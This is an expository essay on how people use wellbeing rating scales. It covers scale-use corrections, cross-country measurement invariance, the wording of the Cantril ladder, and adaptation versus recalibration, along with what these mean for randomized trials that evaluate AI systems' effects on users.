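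The researchers tested their correction by asking respondents to rate their own height from 0 to 100 and, elsewhere, to give it in feet and inches. If the correction removed all the differences in scale use and all the random error, a one-standard-deviation difference in real height would go with a one-standard-deviation difference in rated height. The estimated difference in rated height was 0.49 standard deviations before correction and 0.85 after it. For weight, the estimate rose from 0.40 to 0.91. Part of the improvement occurs because the correction also removes random error and so divides by a smaller standard deviation. In later data from a different sample, The Unjournal reports that the plain correlation for height rose only from 0.49 to 0.60, and for weight from 0.23 to 0.51.

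Shifting and stretching the scale do not describe how everyone uses it. In the data with 388 questions, the lines relating one person's calibration answers to another's were close to straight, but *The econometrics of happiness* (Barrington-Leigh, 2024) describes people who simplify the scale by considering only a few of its points, which is particularly common among those with little education. Someone who uses only 0, 5 and 10 will report no change while their life slowly improves, and then a gain of five points at once.

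### Why the correction changed anxiety more than life satisfaction

Economists often use regressions to estimate how wellbeing differs between people who are alike in all but one recorded characteristic. The correction barely changed most of these estimates for life satisfaction, but it changed several for freedom from anxiety. The table gives the estimated differences in points on the 100-point scale, before and after correction.

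| Characteristic | Life satisfaction | Freedom from anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Log household income | 5.1 → 5.1 | 2.0 → 2.4 |
| Unemployed | −8.3 → −9.2 | −7.7 → −7.0 |
| Married | 9.7 → 8.9 | 4.7 → 3.1 |
| College degree | 2.1 → 1.3 | 3.3 → 2.2 |
| Religious attendance, per step | 1.9 → 1.6 | 1.8 → 0.9 |

Religious attendance had six levels, from "never" to "more than once a week". Before correction, the most frequent attenders scored about 9 points higher on freedom from anxiety than people who never attended, other things equal, and the correction halved that gap.

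The reason lies in where the average answer to each question falls. For each step up in attendance, people's shifters were 0.66 points higher and their stretchers 0.04 lower. At 60, where the researchers centred the shifters, frequent attenders give higher ratings for the same thing. Because they also spread their answers less, this difference shrinks towards the top of the scale and grows towards the bottom:

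difference per step = 0.66 − 0.04 × (average answer − 60)

Life satisfaction averaged about 67, and at that level the difference in scale use is 0.4 points. Freedom from anxiety averaged 54, where the difference is 0.9 points. Other groups showed similar patterns. Their ratings nearly matched on calibration questions that averaged about 70 and diverged on those that averaged about 55. Average life satisfaction happened to be close to the level where scale use mattered least, so the same habits could distort it more in a population that averaged 55.

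Correction had a much larger effect on the spread of wellbeing. The variance fell by more than half for all four questions based on the ONS4. Under the researchers' preferred method, the standard deviation of life satisfaction fell from about 26 points to about 17. Roughly four fifths of the drop in variance came from removing response error, and only one fifth from removing differences in scale use.

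The exact size of the drop depends on the assumption that people make errors as large when rating their lives as when answering calibration questions. When the researchers instead removed only the errors that did not recur in the follow-up, the variance fell by about half as much. If the full correction is right, raw figures make people's wellbeing look much more unequal than it is, and make effects expressed in standard deviations look smaller by a factor of about 1.5. With the full correction, a trial that reported an improvement of 0.10 standard deviations would have found one of about 0.15.

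### The sample and a second look at income

The recruits from Mechanical Turk were younger and better educated than Americans overall, and Black and Hispanic people were underrepresented. The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025) contains evaluations by Kaiser and another economist, Alberto Prati, who both praised the method highly. Kaiser thought the small changes to the life satisfaction estimates might be good news for the field, but he wanted to see them replicated in more traditional surveys and outside the United States, where people may use scales differently. He also asked for a direct comparison with HOPIT, the standard statistical model for correcting answers with vignettes.

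His caution about the sample was justified. Benjamin and colleagues repeated the exercise with about 10,000 members of the Understanding America Study, a nationally representative internet panel, and Benjamin presented the results at the 2026 workshop. This time the corrections changed the life satisfaction results substantially, raising the estimate for log income from 3.65 to 5.93 and moving the estimate for unemployment from −5.83 to −7.21.

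The correction had changed as well as the people. The new one used vignettes about life satisfaction itself, so it could pick up habits that the earlier, general correction missed. It is also more exposed to Deaton's objections, although the simplest of them cannot explain the result. If rich respondents had imagined the fictional people as rich, they would have rated them higher, and the correction would have lowered the income estimate. The estimate rose, which means that richer people gave the vignettes lower ratings. The correction is right if richer people are stricter judges in general, but it goes too far if they underrated modest lives because they found them hard to imagine.

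This matters for anyone who converts wellbeing into money. Miles Kimball, another of the researchers, said at the workshop that the correction had made the money value of unemployment five times as large. The estimates Benjamin presented imply a smaller change in the opposite direction. If the logarithms are natural, the income that would offset unemployment falls from about 4.9 times a person's current income (e^(5.83/3.65)) to about 3.4 times (e^(7.21/5.93)). Kimball may have had another calculation in mind.

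Prati's main concern was that a large survey has room for perhaps two or three calibration questions, which he suspects is one reason vignettes have not spread widely in 20 years. Estimating a line requires at least two. In simulations with three or more, Benjamin and colleagues found no detectable bias in their recommended methods, but those simulations assumed that the model's assumptions were true. The Unjournal also lists whether the method works in low-income settings as an open question.

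### What random assignment repairs

In a trial of an AI system, random assignment balances the shifters between the arms, but each person's stretcher still multiplies whatever they gain:

average reported gain = average stretcher × average true gain + covariance of stretcher and true gain

If the stretchers average 1 and are unrelated to how much people benefit, the reported average is correct. It is too high if people with large stretchers benefit more, and too low if they benefit less.

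Suppose that a system raises every user's wellbeing by 0.2 points on a 0 to 10 scale. Half of the users have a stretcher of 0.5, so they report a gain of 0.1, and the other half have a stretcher of 1.5, so they report a gain of 0.3. The average reported gain is 0.2, so a trial would estimate the overall effect correctly. But comparing the two halves would wrongly suggest that the second benefits three times as much.

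Suppose the developers let the system allocate a limited number of hours with a human counsellor to the users who report the largest gains. It would give every hour to the second group, even though an hour does just as much good in the first. The system would switch only if the first group gained more than 0.6 points, over three times as much as the second. More data would not correct this, because stretchers persist. A system that sorted users by how far their scores had moved in the past would select people with large stretchers even more directly.

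The distortion between broad demographic groups is probably much smaller than in this example. Among Benjamin and colleagues' respondents, unemployed people had stretchers about 0.13 larger than otherwise similar people in full-time work, one of the larger gaps in their data. If the workers' average stretcher were 1, a true gain of 0.2 would appear as 0.20 in their ratings and about 0.23 in those of unemployed people. That difference could change a decision when the options are close, but rarely otherwise. Stretchers vary far more between individuals, so the risk is greatest for systems that allocate help person by person.

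Choosing between two kinds of help for the same person is safer. If Ben's stretcher is 0.6, it shrinks the reported benefit of both options by the same proportion, so the better option still has the larger reported benefit, apart from random error.

Random assignment also doesn't prevent bias in a trial if the system changes how people use the scale. A coaching chatbot might encourage its users to describe bad days in milder terms, and their scores could rise even though their days were no better. People's scale use can also drift over time, but drift that affects both arms equally biases the comparison less. As Kaiser said at the workshop, "we know nothing about interventions", because the existing evidence comes from surveys in which nobody received any treatment.

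Trials could test whether a chatbot changes how people use the scale by asking calibration questions in both arms. If users of the chatbot rated the same vignettes higher than the control group did, part of their apparent improvement would come from a change in scale use. Kimball suggested adding a question about something like height, which people can report both in ordinary units and on a 0 to 10 scale. He thinks this would also help detect people who give higher numbers to please the researchers.

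### When people answer different questions

Calibration assumes that people would rank the same things in the same order and differ only in the numbers they assign. This is plausible for ratings of memory or the darkness of a circle, but Benjamin and colleagues concede that it may not hold for life satisfaction. For example, if a promotion brings higher pay and longer hours, one person may count it as an improvement and another as a loss because they value money and free time differently, and no shifter or stretcher can reconcile their scores.

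People also differ in which years of their life, and whose lives, they think about when they answer. Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, gave each of about 3,000 American adults one of eight wellbeing questions. Three were the usual ones on happiness, life satisfaction and the ladder, and five were new. They then asked each person how much weight they had put on various parts of life, periods of time and groups of people.

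On average, respondents to the three usual questions (the ladder, happiness and life satisfaction) gave more weight to the present but also considered the past and the future. They gave most weight to themselves, then to their immediate family, and less to wider circles. They focused more on themselves when answering the ladder question than the other two. Women and unemployed people concentrated more on the present and their families than men and employed people, who gave relatively more weight to their whole lives and to people beyond the family.

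These differences can affect comparisons between groups. When the researchers accounted for how much weight people had put on themselves and on others, some of the estimated gaps in wellbeing between social groups changed. Accounting for differences in time span had no such effect, though the researchers suspect they measured time span too imprecisely to detect an effect.

All of this depends on people knowing how they arrived at an answer, and they may not. There is some reason to trust their reports, because they said they gave more weight to the parts of life that a question explicitly mentioned. The weights they reported also correlated with the trade-offs people made between the same parts of life in an earlier study of hypothetical choices.

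The period people consider when they rate their wellbeing changes what a score means for policy. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions*, show that researchers have interpreted the same survey answers sometimes as wellbeing at the moment and sometimes as wellbeing over a lifetime. Suppose a regression estimates the cost of unemployment at $50,000. That is a single cost if people are rating their present wellbeing, but if they are rating their whole lives, it is, under some simplifying assumptions, a cost for every year, so the total is many times higher.

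The same ambiguity affects trials. At the 2026 workshop, Ori Heffetz, a co-author of all three of these papers, observed that an intervention with short-lived effects can change people's answers if they are thinking about this week, but will hardly change them if they are thinking about their whole life. If one trial asks about the past week and another about life as a whole, a difference between their results may not show which system helped more.

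Wording can narrow the range of interpretations. Replacing "personal" with "family" in one of the new questions made answers much more centred on the family. Another new question, which asked people to rate their "overall personal well-being" from 0 to 10, came closest to capturing their own current wellbeing. That question may suit an evaluator who wants to know how a product affects its users now, but the national surveys that could provide a benchmark ask about life satisfaction instead.

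## Comparing scores across countries and languages

Suppose an AI assistant's users report an average life satisfaction of 7.4 in one country and 6.6 in another. The developer can't conclude that the assistant does more good in the first country. People there may have been more satisfied before they started using it. A baseline survey would reveal that, but not whether a 7 means the same thing in both countries. Translators may have chosen words of different strength, customs about praising and complaining may differ, and people may imagine different things when asked about "the best possible life." Differences in question order and survey method can also add to the gap.

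### Translation and measurement invariance

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it relates to wellbeing in the same way in every group. Researchers test for this by comparing people's answers to several questions about the same thing. In the simplest version, each question has its own straight-line reporting function in each country. Researchers call its shifter the intercept and its stretcher the loading. When the answer options are words, as in the WHO-5, the tests replace the intercept with thresholds, the levels of wellbeing at which people move from one answer to the next. Invariance has three main levels, and each includes the requirements of the level above it in the table.

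| Level | What is the same in every country | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The structure: the same statements reflect the same underlying thing | Treating the questionnaire as a measure of one thing everywhere |
| Metric | The loadings | Comparing how strongly wellbeing is related to other things, such as income |
| Scalar | The intercepts or thresholds | Comparing average scores |

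Comparing average scores across countries requires the strictest level of measurement invariance because the difference between two countries' averages includes any difference between their intercepts. Within one country, everyone has the same intercept, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from another's.

Suppose a translator renders "active and vigorous" with a word closer to "athletic", and people rate that statement half a step lower on average as a result. The country's average WHO-5 score falls by 2 points out of 100, although people's wellbeing is no worse. An invariance test can detect this, because people in that country score lower on this statement than people elsewhere who gave the same answers to the other four. Researchers can then use a statistical model that allows for the difference in translation, but adding up the answers leaves the error in.

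The test cannot detect a response habit that affects every statement equally. If modesty lowered all five answers by half a step, the average would fall by 10 points and the test would show little or no problem. It also cannot check single-question measures, such as the ladder or life satisfaction, because there are no other answers to compare.

### Tests of the WHO-5

In *The WHO-5 well-being index*, Sischka, Costa and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 43,469 workers in 35 European countries, interviewed at home in 2015. The structure and loadings were approximately the same in every country, but the thresholds were not. Country averages from a model that allowed for these differences correlated at only 0.77 with averages on the ordinary score. For example, Luxembourg and Lithuania had nearly the same ordinary average, but Lithuania's was significantly higher in the model.

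They also estimated how much scores would differ between people with equal wellbeing in each pair of countries. On the 100-point scale, the typical difference was about 3 points and the largest was about 8.5, averaged over all levels of wellbeing and ignoring direction. The differences were smallest in the middle of the scale. In Albania, Bulgaria and Slovakia, people with low wellbeing scored higher than expected and people with high wellbeing scored lower, so ordinary scores would understate the gap between the two groups.

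Running a trial in each country and comparing the effects instead of the averages may not avoid the problem, because unequal thresholds can still stretch or compress the effects. In the data from Sischka and colleagues, a one-unit difference in estimated wellbeing corresponded to about 15 points on the WHO-5 in one country and 26 in another. A chatbot that improved wellbeing equally in both could appear 1.7 times as effective in the second. Dividing each effect by the standard deviation of that country's scores would cancel a simple stretch, but the same benefit would then look larger wherever people's real wellbeing varied less.

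Sischka and other colleagues repeated the test with 259,389 adolescents in 43 countries, using a school survey from 2022. *Cross-National Validation of the WHO-5 Well-Being Index Within Adolescent Populations*, published in 2025, again found a common structure and similar loadings but unequal thresholds. The researchers identified 47.2% of the loadings and thresholds as differing between countries, compared with 28.9% among the workers. The index does not necessarily work worse for adolescents, because the average sample per country was about five times as large, and larger samples reveal smaller differences. The researchers judged the overall distortion of scores to be "only modest". They had to leave out Serbia because its questionnaire accidentally omitted one of the six answer options.

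Cosma, Költő and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement Invariance of the WHO-5 Well-Being Index*, had a more pessimistic result with adolescents in 15 countries. They dropped the statement about feeling cheerful and in good spirits, and still had to let the thresholds of two other statements differ between countries. The 2025 study disputes the need to drop a statement, because most measures of model fit had been acceptable with all five. Dropping one would also make the scores incomparable with almost all other published results.

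The most favourable result comes from Latin America. *Is the meaning of subjective well-being similar in Latin American countries?* found that the WHO-5 met a stricter standard than scalar invariance among 5,183 people in 12 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Spanish is the main language in all 12, which may partly explain the result, but small differences are also harder to detect with samples averaging about 430 people per country. *Psychometric Properties of the WHO-5 Well-Being Index among Nurses* compared even smaller samples from Spain, Chile and Norway and found that the weights of the statements differed. The statement about good spirits seemed less stable in comparisons between the Norwegians and the two Spanish-speaking groups. Both studies are consistent with translation being part of the problem, but neither isolates the effect of language.

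### Response customs in the United States and the Netherlands

Correcting for customs that affect every answer requires a different method, such as anchoring vignettes. In *Life Satisfaction* (2009), Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest used vignettes to compare Americans with the Dutch. They found that Americans were more likely to call themselves very satisfied or very dissatisfied, while the Dutch tended to answer near the middle. Life satisfaction also varied much more with income in the United States.

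The same economists estimated how such differences affect satisfaction with household income, a narrower question than life satisfaction. In *Are Americans Really Less Happy With Their Incomes?* (2011), Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest used internet panels, with 1,113 Americans and a Dutch panel of about 2,250 households. About 64% of the Dutch said they were satisfied or very satisfied with their income, compared with 46% of Americans, even though American incomes were higher on average.

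Respondents then rated four fictional families, whose incomes were half, equal to, twice and four times the median in the respondent's own country. Americans gave lower ratings at every income level. For the family on the median income, 45% of Americans chose one of the two dissatisfied answers, compared with 22% of the Dutch. Americans seem to have applied a stricter standard. A preference for extreme answers alone would not explain the difference, because fewer Americans than Dutch respondents called themselves "very satisfied" with their own incomes.

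The researchers used the ratings to simulate how the Dutch would have described their incomes if they had used American standards. The share who were satisfied or very satisfied fell from 60.6% to 45.9%, close to the model's estimate of 43.2% for Americans. The correction removed about 85% of the gap between the countries.

It depends on people in both countries seeing the fictional families in the same way, and a formal test rejected that assumption. The Netherlands gives poor households more support, such as housing subsidies, so a family on half the median income may really live better there. To check how much this mattered, the researchers relied on one family at a time to work out the difference in standards:

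| Families used for the correction | Dutch, own standards | Dutch, American standards | Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 60.6% | 45.9% | 43.2% |
| Only the richest | 60.8% | 48.2% | 43.7% |
| Only the poorest | 60.8% | 42.4% | 43.7% |

The remaining gap ranges from 4.5 percentage points in favour of the Dutch to 1.3 in favour of the Americans, so we can't tell from these data which population is more satisfied. But all three corrections remove most of the original gap. These corrections are for incomes judged against each country's own median, and a correction for life as a whole might not be the same size.

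The correction also changed results within each country. The estimated effect of income on income satisfaction rose by about 40% in the United States and about 25% in the Netherlands, partly because richer Americans had a higher standard for calling an income very satisfactory. If an AI system raised people's earnings, an evaluator using uncorrected answers would underestimate how much it improved their satisfaction with their incomes.

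Differences in how people from different countries use rating scales also affect comparisons of life satisfaction. *Do Danes and Italians rate life satisfaction in the same way?*, a vignette study of older people in ten European countries, found that these differences explained much of the variation in the raw data. Correcting for them significantly changed the ranking of the countries.

### What people picture at the top of the ladder

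The wording of the Cantril ladder may steer people towards particular ideas of the best possible life. Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024), in *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, tested this on 1,581 adults in the UK, whom they recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person saw one of five versions of the question:

- the original ladder
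- the same question without the ladder
- a version that also dropped the words "bottom" and "top"
- a version about the happiest possible life, with neither the ladder nor those words
- the same again, but about the most harmonious life

Participants rated their own lives, wrote five short descriptions of each end of the scale, and said which level they would prefer. The researchers counted how many of the words describing the top of the scale appeared in standard dictionaries of words related to power and money.

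The share was 17.3% with the original ladder and fell to about 11% without the ladder, 7% without "bottom" and "top", and 5% when the question was about harmony. These counts are rough because the power dictionary includes everyday words such as "own" and "allow", but other methods of analysing the text gave similar results. Without the ladder, people still wrote about money, but more about financial security and less about being rich. They also mentioned health and relationships more often.

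Most of the words people used for the top of the ladder had nothing to do with power or money. Given a random pair of descriptions, one of the original ladder and one of the version without it, a statistical model would have correctly identified which was which 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The ladder influences what people think about but far from fully determines it.

The preferred level averaged 8.39 with the original ladder and 8.87 without it. Fewer than a third of the people who saw the ladder wanted to be at 10, even though 10 stood for the best possible life for them, and no version led a majority to choose 10. Nilsson and colleagues could not explain why. If preferred levels differ between countries, perhaps because some cultures value modesty more, an average of 8 could be close to what people want in one country and well below it in another.

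Scores on the original ladder were also the most strongly related to people's views of their own social status. The standardised coefficient was 0.54, compared with 0.43 for the version without a ladder and 0.31 for the happiness version. This is weaker evidence than the word counts. The drop from 0.54 to 0.43 could be due to chance, and people also used a picture of a ladder to rate their social status, which could have made the two sets of answers more alike.

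The researchers tested the original question and the version without a ladder in February 2022 and the other three versions in March, so only comparisons within each month are randomized. The study shows that wording can change what people have in mind, but because it took place in one country and one language, it does not show that the ladder means different things in, say, Japan and Brazil. Nilsson and colleagues suspect that the effect is stronger outside the West, where harmony and modesty often matter more, but they did not test this. They think the ordinary life satisfaction question probably avoids some of the associations with power and wealth because it does not use the image of a ladder.

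### How far national averages reflect living conditions

National averages are closely related to living conditions. The World Happiness Report, which publishes the best-known ranking of ladder averages, has repeatedly found higher scores in countries with higher incomes, longer healthy life expectancy and more people who have someone to count on in times of trouble. This relationship would be weak if translation and custom caused most of the differences between countries.

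The ladder's association with wealth could explain part of the link with income, but it less obviously explains the link with health. Researchers measure social support by asking the same people who rate their lives, so a national habit of giving positive answers could raise both figures, but it cannot make people live longer. Richer countries also tend to have better health, so the links with income, health and social support are not three independent pieces of evidence.

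Comparisons between similar countries can also be wrong even when the relationship across the whole world is strong. If differences in scale use can shift a country's average by half a point, a country at 7.5 is still well ahead of one at 4.5, but countries at 6.9 and 6.6 could change places. A developer comparing its users in several rich countries will usually see small gaps like the second. Correcting for scale use can help, at least for income satisfaction. Bonsang and van Soest (2010), whose results Kapteyn and colleagues describe, found that correcting with vignettes brought the income satisfaction of people over 50 in ten European countries closer in line with their actual incomes.

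In its 2025 guidelines, the OECD concludes from more than a decade of research that subjective wellbeing data are meaningful for policy. One can accept this and still doubt rankings of countries with similar scores, since a score can contain useful information about people's lives without meaning exactly the same thing in every language.

The OECD also commissioned a review of whether the usual questions suit people outside the wealthy countries where much of the research took place. Smith, Frieling and colleagues (2025), in *Globally inclusive measures of subjective well-being*, found that the evidence behind the 2013 guidelines came from a wide range of countries, but with important gaps both between and within them. They identified four aspects of wellbeing that existing measures do not capture well:

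- low-arousal positive affect, meaning quiet good feelings such as calm
- relational affect, or feelings connected with other people
- social wellbeing
- relational wellbeing

None of the OECD's three core questions directly covers any of these. If an AI system eased tensions within families, the standard scores might reflect little of the benefit, and they would miss the most in countries where people regard harmony with others as central to a good life. Adding new questions would not immediately solve the problem, because Smith and colleagues found little evidence so far that most of the candidate questions are reliable and valid. They proposed a set for further testing.

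## Adaptation and changing standards

Following the same people over time avoids the problems of translation and national custom, but changes in their scores can still be hard to interpret. After an improvement in people's lives, their scores may rise in the first month and be almost back to their earlier level a year later. One possible reason is adaptation, in which wellbeing itself falls back towards its earlier level as people get used to the change. The other is recalibration, in which people's lives are still better but they now judge them by a stricter standard.

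### Lottery winners, accident victims and the set point

Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), in *Lottery winners and accident victims*, compared 22 winners of major lottery prizes with 22 controls and 29 people paralysed in accidents. They expected two processes to limit the effect of winning: contrast, which would make ordinary pleasures seem small beside the win, and habituation, which would weaken the new pleasures that money buys as they were repeated. The winners were no happier than the controls, and they took less pleasure in everyday events.

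The study became the best-known evidence for the set-point hypothesis, which holds that each person has a usual level of happiness, fixed largely by temperament, and returns to it after good or bad fortune. If people adapted this way to every kind of change, no AI system could raise anyone's wellbeing for long.

The study is too weak to support such a claim. With 22 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, which are very large for this kind of research. It also had no measurements from before the wins or the accidents. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) points out that the accident victims did not fit the hypothesis, since they rated themselves significantly less happy than the controls. The common belief that they had recovered may come from a remark in the original paper that their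 ratings were still above the middle of the scale.

Better evidence came from panel surveys, which interview the same people year after year and so record their scores before and after an event. In a German panel of more than 24,000 people, Richard Lucas and colleagues found that, on average, newlyweds returned to their earlier life satisfaction within a few years, while widowed people took about eight years to come close to theirs. People who lost their jobs did not fully recover, even after finding new ones. In later work with German and British panels, Lucas found that people's life satisfaction dropped when they became disabled and recovered little afterward.

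Clark and colleagues (2008) examined twenty years of the German data and could not reject complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child or being laid off. This result does not establish that people adapted completely, especially to rare events. Men who stayed unemployed showed little sign of adapting. Scores often began to change before the event, so a baseline taken shortly before a divorce is already too low.

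A later lottery study by Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini had a far better design. They surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Large prizes raised life satisfaction for more than a decade, with no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were clearly smaller.

So adaptation depends on what has changed and on which question researchers ask. But all these studies measured reported satisfaction, which can return to an earlier score even if wellbeing has not returned to its earlier level.

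### Two explanations for a fading gain

Adding time to the reporting function makes the difference exact. Leaving out random error,

*r*(*t*) = *a*(*t*) + *b*(*t*)·*w*(*t*)

where *r* is the reported score, *w* is wellbeing, and *a* and *b* are the shifter and stretcher. Adaptation is a change in *w*, and recalibration is a change in *a* or *b*.

Suppose that a trial gives half its participants an AI assistant. The control group reports 6.0 throughout. The group with the assistant reports 6.4 after one month and 6.1 after twelve, so the reported gain falls from 0.4 points to 0.1. If *a* was 0 and *b* was 1 at one month, at least four accounts of the twelfth month fit equally well:

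| What happened | *w* | *a* | *b* | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People adapted | 6.1 | 0 | 1 | 6.1 |
| They marked every life 0.3 lower | 6.4 | −0.3 | 1 | 6.1 |
| They stretched the scale to cover better lives | 6.4 | 0 | 0.953 | 6.1 |
| They adapted a little and became a little stricter | 6.25 | −0.15 | 1 | 6.1 |

The stretcher can hide three quarters of the gain by falling less than 5%, because it multiplies a person's whole level of wellbeing, not just the part the assistant added.

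Taking the assistant away would not show whether people had adapted or had started rating themselves more strictly. If they had adapted because their aspirations rose, they would return to their old circumstances with higher aspirations, and might report 5.7. If they had started rating themselves 0.3 points more strictly, their wellbeing would return to 6.0 and they would also report 5.7.

Prati and Senik describe the same ambiguity in the flat national averages of the Easterlin Paradox. The "hedonic treadmill" account is that rising aspirations make people harder to satisfy. The recalibration account, which they call rescaling, is that people become more satisfied but also rate their satisfaction more strictly. Prati and Senik call the two accounts "observationally equivalent" and do not try to estimate how much each contributes.

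### Asking people to rate their past again

Researchers can look for recalibration in one way by asking people how satisfied they were at an earlier date and comparing the answer with what they said then. Health researchers have used this method, called the then-test, since the 1970s. If someone reported a 7 last year but now rates last year a 6, and remembers it correctly, their standard has become stricter by one point.

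Prati and Senik applied this correction to American surveys from 1959 to 2008 that asked people where they stood on the Cantril ladder now and where they had stood five years earlier. For example, the average was 6.58 in 1959 and 6.81 in 1964, but respondents in 1964 rated their position five years earlier at only 5.92 on average, 0.66 below the 1959 figure. Prati and Senik attribute 0.12 of such a gap to faulty memory, which leaves 0.54 to be explained by a stricter standard. If the whole scale had moved up by that amount, the 1964 average would be 7.35 on the 1959 scale.

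Repeating this correction every five years produces a rise in average satisfaction over the half-century to 2008, whereas the uncorrected series had no clear trend within any of the three survey programmes that supplied the data. Satisfaction roughly doubled if the scale only shifted, and grew about 2.5 times, to 17.2 on the 1959 scale, if the bottom stayed fixed and the top rose. Income per head almost tripled over the same period.

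The result depends heavily on the estimate of memory error. To get it, Prati and Senik asked about 1,600 Americans to rate their lives and, two weeks later, to recall that rating, assuming that nobody's standard changes much in that time. The remembered scores were 0.12 too low on average. Prati and Senik then assumed that the average error is the same after five years. Their evidence is that 557 people in the UK recalled their income bracket from one and two years earlier, and the average error was the same for both. But people can look up or work out their past income, and the UK data go back only two years.

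The corrected series still rises if the memory error is as large as 0.6 points. An error of about 0.8 points would explain the entire average gap between what people reported and what others later remembered, leaving no recalibration to correct. In a South African sample that Prati and Senik cite, the error was already about 0.45 points after two weeks.

A more basic objection is that people may infer their past satisfaction rather than remember it. Richard Easterlin, after whom the paradox is named, thinks they recall their circumstances, such as a smaller flat and an older car, and work out how satisfied they would be with them today. Remembered scores would then be low even if nobody had changed how they use the scale. The correction estimates how satisfaction would have developed if recalibration explains the gap, but it doesn't test that explanation.

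The method gives plausible results in crises, when people may lower their standards. Ukrainians' average life evaluation was the same in 2023 as in 2018, before the full-scale Russian invasion, but the corrected series shows a substantial loss. There is also some support from German panel data, where major life events explained 1.5 to 2 times as much of the variation in corrected scores as in ordinary ones. Most people Prati and Senik asked said what they meant by 0 and 10 had changed somewhat. However, Odermatt and Stutzer (2019) compared remembered and reported scores in the same German panel and concluded that recalibration could not fully explain how life satisfaction changes after major events.

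### Remembering only the direction of change

Remembering whether life has become better or worse should be easier than remembering a number. Kaiser (2022), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, applied this idea to the British Household Panel Survey, which asked people whether they were more satisfied with life than a year ago, less satisfied, or about the same. If someone reports 7 in both years but says they have become more satisfied, the second 7 should stand for a higher level of satisfaction than the first.

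With enough such answers, a statistical model can estimate which events are associated with changes in how people use the scale. Unemployment and widowhood had the largest effects. Correcting for these effects rarely changed the sign or statistical significance of Kaiser's results, which suggests that recalibration within a few years does not overturn most findings about life events. The method is less informative about the size of a shift, because the answers give only a direction.

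Fabian (2022) looked for recalibration with a method meant to limit the effect of memory errors. He asked 278 master's students and 1,050 Australian adults to draw a line showing their life satisfaction over the past ten years, to rate their present satisfaction from 1 to 10, and to give the rating they would have given ten years earlier. Since the line and the earlier rating both rely on memory, a false memory should affect both in a similar way. In 13.6% of cases, the line and the ratings disagreed sharply enough to suggest recalibration. Some people drew a steep rise but gave the same rating for both dates, and others drew a rise but gave a lower rating for the present.

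More than half of that 13.6% were people whose line and numbers moved in opposite directions, which careless answering could also produce. The rest could have used steps so wide that even a large change did not move them to another number. Fabian claimed only that forgetting does not sufficiently explain patterns like these, not that the study had proved recalibration.

These studies all depend on people remembering honestly and in the same way, and there is good reason to doubt that they do. Prati compared the yearly satisfaction scores of over 27,000 British panel members with their own accounts of whether they had become more satisfied. He found widespread inconsistencies that the limits of the scale could not fully explain. Happy people tended to remember more improvement than their yearly scores showed, and unhappy people tended to remember more deterioration.

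This error can look exactly like recalibration. Suppose an AI companion keeps its users' wellbeing ratings at 8, where they were before. Because the users feel good, they say their lives have improved since last year. A researcher using Kaiser's method would conclude that their lives had improved and that they were now rating them by a stricter standard, although nothing had changed.

Memory errors also differ between questions. After two weeks, Americans remembered their life evaluations as lower than they had been. But *Accounting for interpersonal and intrapersonal variability* (2022) explains that when people look back on their feelings, their ratings are often higher than the average of the ratings they made at the time. Researchers usually attribute this to the weight people give intense moments. The study, a reanalysis of data from 92 people, considers another reason, which is that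 a vague request to sum up a period leaves people free to report something other than the average. Either way, a memory correction for the ladder cannot simply be applied to a question about happiness or anxiety.

### Tests that need no memory

Repeating calibration questions avoids relying on respondents' memory. In the trial of the assistant, both groups could rate the same two fictional people after one month and again after twelve. Suppose the control group rates them 3 and 7 both times. If users of the assistant rate them 2.7 and 6.7 at twelve months, they have moved the whole scale by 0.3 points. If they rate them about 2.9 and 6.7, they have stretched it. If they still rate them 3 and 7, adaptation more likely explains the fall in their own scores.

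The difference between the second and third answers is small, so a trial would need many participants to detect it. Users may also come to see the fictional people differently. Someone who has had an assistant handle their paperwork for a year may think worse of a life in which nobody does, and so rate it lower even if their use of the scale has not changed. Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, notes that vignette studies typically find modest recalibration, and that large long-running surveys rarely include vignettes.

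Harrison proposed using life events as the fixed point instead. If people now stretch the scale to cover better lives, the same event should change their score by fewer points. He used about 650,000 observations from the German panel from 1991 to 2022 to track the effects of five events: starting a relationship, moving in together, separating, losing a spouse and becoming unemployed. Their average effect on life satisfaction fell by about 35%. If stretching explains the whole decline, one point on today's scale covers about 1.5 times as much wellbeing as a point in the early 1990s (1/0.65 ≈ 1.54).

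That assumes the events themselves are as good or bad as they used to be. Separation may hurt less when more people are single, and unemployment may hurt less where it carries less stigma. Harrison adjusts for age and for how common each event is in a person's region and age group, but no list of adjustments can rule out every real change. His test also cannot detect a shift of the whole scale, because that would leave the effects of events unchanged.

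Kahneman and Krueger (2006) took another approach and compared life satisfaction with reports of momentary feelings, reasoning that recalibration would affect only the former. As Harrison recounts, they found that life circumstances had similar effects on both and saw "scant evidence" of recalibration. Researchers can also ask people how they choose a number. Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, used long interviews to examine this process, including whether the same person's answers remain comparable over time. Interviews can reveal a change of standard that doesn't show in the score, but they depend on people's insight into their own reasoning.

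The long-run results are less of a concern for a one-year trial. Even Prati and Senik's larger estimates of a pure shift, more than 5 points over about half a century, amount to about 0.1 points a year, and such a drift would affect both arms.

### When the treatment changes the standard

Random assignment balances scale use between the two arms only at the start. If everyone within an arm uses the scale in the same way, the reported difference at a later date is

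(*a*ₜ − *a*꜀) + (*b*ₜ·*w*ₜ − *b*꜀·*w*꜀)

where ₜ stands for the treated group and ꜀ for the control group. If the treatment changes *a* or *b*, the difference remains in the result, and neither a larger sample nor subtracting each person's starting score will remove it.

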